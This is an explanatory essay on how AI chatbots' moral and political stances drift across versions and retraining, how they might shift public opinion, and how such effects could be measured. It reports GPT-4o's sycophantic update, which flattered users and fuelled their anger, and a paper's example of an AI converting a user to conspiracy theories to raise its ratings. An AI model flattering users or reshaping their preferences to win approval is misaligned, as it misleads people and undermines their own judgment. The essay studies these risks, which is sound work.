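Real updates are harder to interpret than these experiments. The best-known comparison, *Turning Right?* (*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, 2025), put the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test to several ChatGPT models more than 3,000 times each, according to Euronews (2025). The models' answers stayed in the test's "libertarian left" area, but the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time.

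Gizmodo reports that GPT-3.5 moved further than GPT-4. One explanation the researchers considered is that GPT-3.5 had more users and adapted to their views. But a deployed model doesn't learn from conversations by itself, so this could have happened only if OpenAI had used them in training. Newer pretraining text is also a doubtful explanation, because the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 had the same training-data cutoff. If the study compared versions from that period, something else must have caused the shift.

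Naser (2026), cited by Kaplan, traced moral values across released editions of 14 models. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, summarises their result as more hedging and a small drift to the right, often at the time of a new release. A release usually changes both the pretraining data and the post-training, so we can't tell from the timing which one caused the drift.

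Changes that reverse from one release to the next are more informative, because newer text should push a model's stances in a fairly steady direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on whether they treat matching requests from opposite political sides alike, in tone and in helpfulness. GPT-5 scored 64.7 percent, GPT-5.1 scored 52.1, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0, and GPT-5.5 rose to 57.2. OpenAI lists a September 2024 cutoff for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so newer text is unlikely to explain the first fall of almost 13 points. But these scores measure even-handedness, which could fall without any change in a model's average stance.

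Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in open models. In *The Moving Target*, they tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on truthfulness, fairness and safety. The average score changed by 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. These tests don't measure moral stances, and Fan and colleagues point out that pretraining data and fine-tuning changed between generations, as did model size in many cases.

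The format of the questions is another problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, varying the wording, option order and labels. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often answered "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. Other models had different biases, and newer models were not consistently less biased. A new version that had only lost a bias toward "no" could therefore seem to have changed its moral views. The same error could affect the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with statements.

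None of these comparisons separates the effect of new pretraining data from that of new post-training. A direct test would train four models, combining pretraining text that ends in either 2015 or 2025 with example answers written to reflect opinion in either year. If the models' answers about abortion changed with the example answers but not with the pretraining text, newer pretraining data would matter little for direct questions. Bhatia and colleagues in effect ran half of this experiment by varying the example answers while keeping the pretraining text the same. They left varying the pretraining text to future work.

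### Changes under an unchanged name

The earlier calculations assume that a model stays fixed if its developer never retrains it, but a hosted service may still change. Huang put matching questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again in August 2026, through the same channel and with the model's reasoning switched off. Over seven weeks, the effect of answer order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care.

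According to Anthropic's documentation, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it may change the surrounding software, such as the safety filters and the system that routes requests. Huang could not identify which part had changed.

These results don't show a shift in moral stance. When Huang repeated identical prompts to two other Claude models after two to four weeks, their average stance moved by at most 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a user who used to get an answer about putting down an animal and now gets a refusal would reasonably say the service had changed.

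*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a larger change in a different kind of behaviour. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in a test built around conversations that could feed delusions. In October, the balance had reversed for the model offered under the same name in OpenAI's API. Different teams ran the two tests, which might explain some of the difference, although GPT-4o's results were about the same both times.

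Consumer chatbots give the company even more freedom to change things. Vasilyev asked five versions of Mistral, Gemini and Claude chatbots to judge 40 actions by US presidents, twice a day for 30 days. Each score ran from −5 for a very harmful long-term effect on the country to +5 for a very beneficial one. Three services changed during the month:

| Service | What a user could see | What changed in the judgments |
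|---|---|---|
| Mistral | A renamed option, then a missing one | Scores became milder, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | Nothing | On five days, scores of zero rose from about 2.5 to 14 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A later data cutoff, if the user asked for it | Longer comments and lower scores for proposed reforms, but little change in scores for presidents' actions |

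The Opus episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 hadn't changed during the month, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

The Sonnet episode comes closest to a natural experiment on recency. On most days the model gave its cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026. Seven extra months of text, if the model had them, made little difference to its judgments of past presidents. This is weak evidence, because models are often wrong about their own cutoffs and Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration on those days. The 40 actions also all dated from January 2026 or earlier, so newer text could only add hindsight about them.

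Scores usually depended more on the company than on the date. After 25 days, the scores of the Gemini and Claude versions had changed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Most differences between models on the same day were 0.67 to 0.88 points.

Some changes happen without any announcement. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) covers 12 models over more than 100 days. Vasilyev notes that it found both gradual drift and sudden changes, and that known updates explained only some of the sudden changes.

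### What users' approval taught GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how quickly post-training can change a chatbot's behaviour. According to OpenAI, the update, released on April 25, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 as a quick remedy, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

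OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company concluded that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

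Even this case has more than one possible cause. OpenAI said the update also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The ratings are the most plausible cause because they reward agreement directly, while there is no obvious reason why newer text would make a model more flattering.

A sycophantic model's answers about meat depend on the user. A cattle farmer gets the answer that farming is honourable, and a vegan gets the answer that it is cruel. In the earlier calculations, drift in one model moves everybody the same way. Sycophancy would instead strengthen whatever each person already believed, and the average of the model's answers might not change at all.

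A model's moral answers can depend on the user. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users discussed abortion with two versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When Grok 3 took a position, its average score was 9.24 with strongly liberal users and 5.05 with moderately liberal ones. With Grok 4.3, five months later, the averages were 4.41 and 5.05. Each average comes from only 22 to 44 answers, because both versions usually avoided taking a position. Still, a study that simulated only moderate liberals would have missed the large change in Grok's answers to strong liberals.

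### Revising the written rules

Developers also change stances on purpose. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included a rule that the model should not try to change anyone's mind. If a user insisted that the earth was flat, the model was supposed to state the scientific consensus and then let the matter drop. A revision in February 2025 put more emphasis on seeking the truth with the user and included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

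That revision came ten weeks before the GPT-4o update, so the written rule against flattery was already in force when OpenAI released a model that broke it. A rule affects a model only through the training or prompts that apply it, and in this case a reward for approval outweighed them.

The February 2025 version also covers contested questions, on which the model should describe the main views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support and the evidence for it. On grave violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, the model should say plainly that they are wrong. That stance is fixed whatever the training data contain, but the attention owed to each view on a contested question changes as its support changes. A model with an old cutoff could follow the rule faithfully and still give objections to eating meat the share of attention they deserved five years earlier.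 Recent data or web search therefore matters more for contested questions.

Anthropic has also changed its approach more than once. The constitution it published in May 2023 was mostly a list of short principles, some adapted from the United Nations' 1948 declaration of human rights and others from Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 it published a much longer document explaining its reasons. In it, Anthropic writes that human moral traditions are still growing and that Claude's ethics should be able to grow too. It also calls the record of human culture in Claude's training data a better moral resource than anything the company could write.

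This approach gives pretraining text a larger role than a list of rules would. But under the same document, Claude is meant to be reticent about its own opinions on divisive political questions such as abortion, and to present the arguments even-handedly. New pretraining text might therefore change the view Claude would give if pressed without changing the balanced answer most users get. A survey of Claude's public answers would miss that change, though a test that forced Claude to choose a side might detect it.

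### Who decides when a stance changes

When someone asks a model directly about immigration or abortion, its answer seems to depend mainly on the example answers used in fine-tuning. Ratings also matter if they reward one side over the other. Pretraining text may have more influence on what a model takes for granted, such as whether a lamb recipe needs a moral comment, because a rater checking the recipe is unlikely to consider that question. The evidence for this influence of pretraining is thin and comes largely from the OLMo 2 experiment, in which a model's verb tenses followed its pretraining text while the year it stated came from fine-tuning.

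If this division is right, the retraining interval, the data cutoff and the weight on recent text mostly affect a model's assumptions. A company can change the model's direct answers at any time without adjusting any of the three. It can also retrain on much newer text and keep the direct answers the same by reusing old example answers.

The company decides when these changes reach the public, but it doesn't always choose their content. People who train a model on WildChat may only want a more helpful assistant. Users who clicked the thumbs-up button on GPT-4o's answers didn't mean to decide how it should respond to another person's anger. Kaplan's results suggest that businesses that fine-tune a model for customer service or medical advice could also shift its other behaviour without noticing.

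Outsiders can read and criticise a revised Model Spec or constitution, but they can't inspect most of the example answers and ratings used in training, which probably affect a model's stances more directly. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was blatant. A slight change in how a model describes abortion would be much harder to spot, unless somebody kept asking the same questions and recording the answers.

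## Which changes in public views should a model follow, and how could they be identified?

Recording a model's moral answers over time would show when they changed, but judging whether a change was an improvement requires a standard, and the choice of standard matters a great deal. British opinion, for example, turned against slavery in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a change nearly everyone now welcomes. In the surveys from Bangladesh mentioned earlier, support for army rule rose from 7 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018, a change most readers probably do not welcome. Suppose that people in both countries had been consulting a chatbot throughout.

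### Following current opinion

The simplest standard is that a model should reflect what people think now. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume this when they compare models with old and new surveys, reasoning that historical conditions keep reshaping how people think. The standard has some democratic appeal, because nobody elected OpenAI or Anthropic to correct the public's morals, and a company that only tracks opinion doesn't have to decide who is right.

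A chatbot that followed this standard would have treated slavery as normal until abolitionists had persuaded most Britons that it was wrong. In Bangladesh, its answers would have become more favorable to army rule with each update.

It is also unclear whose opinion should count. Liu and colleagues suggest the average across countries as an ideal, but few countries match it. A survey of Britain in 1780 would have left out the people enslaved in Jamaica, who had the most at stake. And if people have been consulting the model for years, it may have partly shaped the opinion it follows.

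### When the model can change the preferences it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how an AI's actions can change the preferences by which a single person judges it. Most training methods assume instead that people's preferences are fixed and that the AI only has to satisfy them.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want them, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. An AI that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time therefore does best by converting him if it has at least three rounds.

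Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Standard | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Any manipulation counts as a success if it works |
| Initial | The person at the start | Holds people to views they might outgrow |
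| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Constrained | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of their views unchanged | May rule out almost any useful action |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring all later effects | Some influence pays off immediately, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
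| Unambiguous | Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A company that keeps retraining on current opinion comes close to the real-time standard, while one that never retrains effectively uses the initial standard. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not free people whose preferences an AI has locked in, because they may express the same preferences again when asked.

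The mathematics alone also can't be used to tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. A Bristol sugar merchant in 1785 might hate the idea of being talked out of defending slavery but later be glad of it. His preferences have the same structure as Bob's, so any rule based only on that structure must treat the two men alike.

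### Following changes that people would endorse on reflection

The merchant and Bob may differ in how they came to change their minds. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. One test of legitimacy is whether people would endorse a change after thinking it over with good information and without pressure. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists such endorsement among its conditions for acceptable influence, along with a sound basis in evidence and limits on manipulation. It also separates short-term wants from goals, identity and lasting values. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer probably reflects mostly short-term wants.

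*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with chatbots can disempower users, gives criteria for distinguishing moral learning from distortion. A user has learned if they reflect on the AI's perspective, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the resulting view is authentically their own, even if it differs from their old one. A user who only regrets how an action turned out has not necessarily adopted values that aren't their own.

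This standard works better for slavery than following current opinion does. If people who learned about conditions on slave ships tended to become abolitionists, a model could have supported abolition while most of the public still opposed it. Support for army rule might survive reflection if it came from long disappointment with elected governments, but might not if it came from censored news. Readers who accept the standard would have to accept the support that survived, even if they dislike army rule.

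It is hard to find out what people would endorse. If the developer asks them after they have changed their minds, those who were manipulated will often seem to endorse the change. Waiting to see whether a change lasts helps only a little. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns only temporarily, and a shift that fades is unlikely to be a considered one. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that persisted for 14 days, in a direction the researchers had chosen. A lasting change may therefore just result from effective persuasion.

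A harder test would be to show people the best arguments against their new view and then ask whether they still hold it. This would be practical for a few questions, but not for every assumption built into a model.

### Projecting moral progress forward

Even a model that kept up with public opinion perfectly would tend to reinforce whatever most people currently believe. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training models on a forecast of future values. Its example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery.

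Eighteen historical models were trained to represent the people of nine centuries. Each began as one of two Llama 3 models and received further training on one century's text, from a 38-gigabyte collection written between 1221 and 2022. A questionnaire measured each model's values on 19 dimensions, such as loyalty to one's group.

The forecasts extend past answers along a line or a curve. Qiu and colleagues tested a straight line one century ahead and a curve two centuries ahead:

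straight-line forecast = 2 × latest value − previous value

curved forecast = 6 × latest value − 8 × previous value + 3 × the value before that

Suppose objection to some practice scored 10, 20 and 40 out of 100 in three successive centuries. A straight line through the last two scores gives 60 for the next century. A quadratic curve through all three gives 110 for the century after that, which is off the scale. Qiu and colleagues treat off-scale values as very strong preferences and repeat the corresponding training example up to five times.

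Forecasting changes in values didn't clearly beat following current values. One test scored models by how close they came to the values of later centuries. When the researchers trained with direct preference optimization, each time continuing from the previous century's model, following scored 31.7, the straight-line forecast 31.3 and the curved forecast 30.1. In a second test, which simulated people and the AI influencing each other, the curved forecast scored 39.0 and following scored 36.7. With a different training method, both kinds of forecast damaged the models so badly that they could not finish this test. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

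The simulation of two-way influence also seems to leave out part of the loop. In the program's published outline, the AI learns each century from the original historical model, not from the simulated people it has already influenced. The test can show whether an AI speeds up or slows down changes in its users' views, but not what happens when it then learns from those users.

A more basic objection is that the method counts whatever came later as progress. Qiu and colleagues make no assumption about which direction is morally better, and their scoring gives more weight to values further in the future. A straight line through the two surveys from Bangladesh predicts 71 percent support for army rule by 2040, and a model trained on that forecast would favour army rule before most people did. The method might have failed on slavery too. The British slave trade grew during the seventeenth century,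 so a forecast made in 1700 might well have predicted wider acceptance of slavery.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their text is mostly English and that the historical models capture the values of their centuries only weakly. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, which may be part of the reason. They also point out that extending a trend can't produce a moral concept that nobody has thought of yet.

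### Taking no stance

A company could avoid choosing between these standards by having its model present the arguments on contested questions without taking a side. If the model expresses no view, it can't steer people towards an outdated one or further along a trend. People also remain responsible for making up their own minds.

But somebody has to decide which questions are contested. Slavery was contested in Britain in 1790, so a balanced chatbot would have presented the planters' arguments respectfully alongside the abolitionists'. OpenAI's current rules require its models to say plainly that slavery is wrong, which is possible only because the company treats that question as settled. In Bangladesh in 1996, when 7 percent of people favoured army rule, giving both sides equal space would have made a fringe view look respectable. By 2018, equal space would have been close to a fair summary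 of public opinion.

Kanwal and Tran object more broadly that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. A model that stays balanced when someone asks about eating meat still writes lamb recipes without comment. Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment with essays about money and happiness suggests that balance may itself spread.

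For openly contested questions, taking no stance is probably the safest of the four positions, because a company that misjudges public opinion does less damage if its model isn't advocating anything. But this position doesn't help with unstated assumptions. For those, following the changes people would endorse on reflection is the most defensible aim, though also the hardest to measure. All four positions require the company to know something about public opinion, even if only which questions divide people.

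### A changed answer is not always a changed mind

A developer who trains on people's latest answers assumes that those answers are better than the earlier ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable moral answers are over a few days in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

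Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, answers to the repeated pairs differed from the person's usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages. People gave these answers within about two weeks, and few are likely to have revised their principles in that time.

Still, some of the changes were more than random slips. Keswani and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each participant's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Many participants came to rely more on the factor they cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been tired, and the choices alone don't show which. A developer would want to follow the change only in the first case.

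The researchers also trained models on early answers and tested them on later ones. For the 153 least consistent people, prediction errors rose significantly over time in three of four tests. The rise was smaller for everyone else. A model of someone's moral choices can therefore become outdated within days, but updating it may not help if their answers stay just as unstable.

Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large survey, but they can still distort the result. Suppose a tenth of the public objects to leather, and 6 percent of respondents accidentally give the opposite of their real view. The survey will show 14.8 percent objecting. If respondents are less attentive in a later survey and the error rate rises to 20 percent, the figure becomes 26 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Most survey questions are easier than choosing between kidney patients, so errors this large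 are unlikely, but a small apparent shift between two surveys could easily come from mistakes like these.

Forecasts of moral progress make the problem worse because they magnify measurement errors. If each measurement has a typical error of 2 points, the straight-line forecast has a typical error of 4.5 points and the curved one about 21.

To separate noise from change, researchers could repeat some questions within each session, as Keswani and colleagues did, and repeat the whole survey a year later. If 10 percent of answers differ within a session and 15 percent differ after a year, only the extra 5 percentage points are evidence that views have changed. Asking people for their reasons would also help.

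### Estimating feedback from three successive models

Even a real change in views might come from the model. Hardt shows how to measure the feedback strength β from the stances of three successive models, provided that everything else stays constant. In his retraining rule, each model's stance is a fixed independent part plus β times the previous stance. Subtracting one round from the next removes the independent part, which leaves:

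β = (third stance − second stance) / (second stance − first stance)

In the earlier example of a scandal about farm conditions, three successive models had stances of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05. The second step, 0.15, is half the first, 0.3, so β is 0.5. The independent part is then 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and stances will settle at 0.6 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2. A developer could calculate this final value without waiting for stances to reach it.

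The estimate of β is very sensitive to measurement error. If the developer measured the second stance as 0.95 instead of 0.9, the estimate would be 0.29. A measurement of 0.85 would give 0.8.

A more serious problem is that society also changes for other reasons, and Hardt shows that the ratio of the steps then no longer isolates β. Suppose there is no feedback, but news reports about farms move people's own views to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05. Retrained models would show the same three stances, and the formula would again give 0.5.

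Steady moral change distorts the estimate just as badly. If the independent view moves by the same amount every round, successive models eventually move in equal steps too. The formula then gives a β of 1, the threshold for runaway drift, even if the true value is 0.1. If the independent view moves faster each round, the estimate rises above 1. A company that used this method while acceptance of meat was falling faster each year could conclude that its chatbot was causing runaway drift when the chatbot had no effect on those views. Changes in post-training between versions would also distort the estimate.

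### Comparing people who use different models

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing two groups at the same time. Suppose one group uses a model with a stance of 0.6 and the other a newer model with a stance of 0.9. Under Hardt's rule, the independent part is the same for both groups, so it cancels:

β = difference between the groups' writing / difference between the models' stances

If the groups' writing averages 0.9 and 1.05, β is 0.15 / 0.3, or 0.5. A scandal that moved both groups by 0.2 wouldn't affect the result. But the experiment would have to be long. If people's writing covers only 22 percent of the distance to its new level in three months, as in the earlier calculations, a three-month experiment would put β at 0.11 instead of 0.5.

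The most direct design is to keep a random group of users on the older version. Qiu and colleagues proposed this in their study of ChatGPT logs but did not carry it out. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues also assigned people at random, but to a deliberately slanted chatbot rather than an ordinary older version. Carroll and colleagues cite a precedent from Twitter, where Huszár and colleagues (2021) studied a random group of users whose feeds the company had left without algorithmic ranking. That study measured which politicians' posts people saw, not whether their views changed.

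The company would have to keep running the old model and accept some unhappy customers. It might also have to withhold safety fixes, which would have been hard to justify with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Surveys would also be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point on an evenly divided question, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, surveying both groups once for ten minutes would cost about $160,000 in payments to participants alone. Surveying the same people before and after would require fewer participants, but many would drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions.

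People in the two groups would also talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Some users of the old version would switch to a competitor. The two versions should differ only in their training data, so that new features don't affect the result.

Releasing a new version in some regions before others would capture more of the indirect influence, because people mostly talk to their neighbours and read local news. The company would lose revenue wherever it delayed the release, and it would need many regions, since a local scandal or election could otherwise explain the result. It would also have to choose the order at random, whereas laws and commercial priorities usually decide where a product launches first. Text also crosses borders, though releasing by language might limit this. A regulator's order created an accidental version of this design in April 2023 by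 keeping ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, but that is too short for most moral views to change.

Surveys of people who don't use chatbots are much cheaper, because an existing poll would need only one or two extra questions. Suppose acceptance of eating veal falls from 80 to 70 percent among chatbot users over three years, and from 76 to 71 percent among everyone else. The estimated effect of chatbots would be the extra 5-point fall, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. That assumption is doubtful, since users are probably younger, and young people's views may already have been changing faster. Polls from before ChatGPT's release could show whether they were. People who never use a chatbot also read articles and hear opinions that chatbots have influenced, so the comparison would miss part of the effect. It would also measure the effect of using chatbots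 rather than the effect of updating them.

Researchers could also compare topics. If models influence opinion, views should move more on questions where models take a side than on similar questions where they don't. Most of the polls already exist, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models edit posts towards gun control and against atheism, which suggests topics to compare. Yakura and colleagues' podcast study made a similar comparison with vocabulary, but moral topics are harder to match than words. In their written rules, developers ask for balance mainly on questions that divide the public, and opinion on those questions may move differently anyway. A model may also take a side because opinion was already moving that way when its training text was written. The clearest evidence would come from a topic on which public opinion had been steady when a company reversed its model's stance.

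Randomly assigning people to the old or new version of a model, and comparing their views across topics, would rule out more of these explanations. Suppose the two versions give different answers about fur but the same answers about divorce. If the models are influencing people, the two groups' views should come to differ on fur but not on divorce. If they came to differ on both, the cause would more likely be something else about the new version, such as what people used it for.
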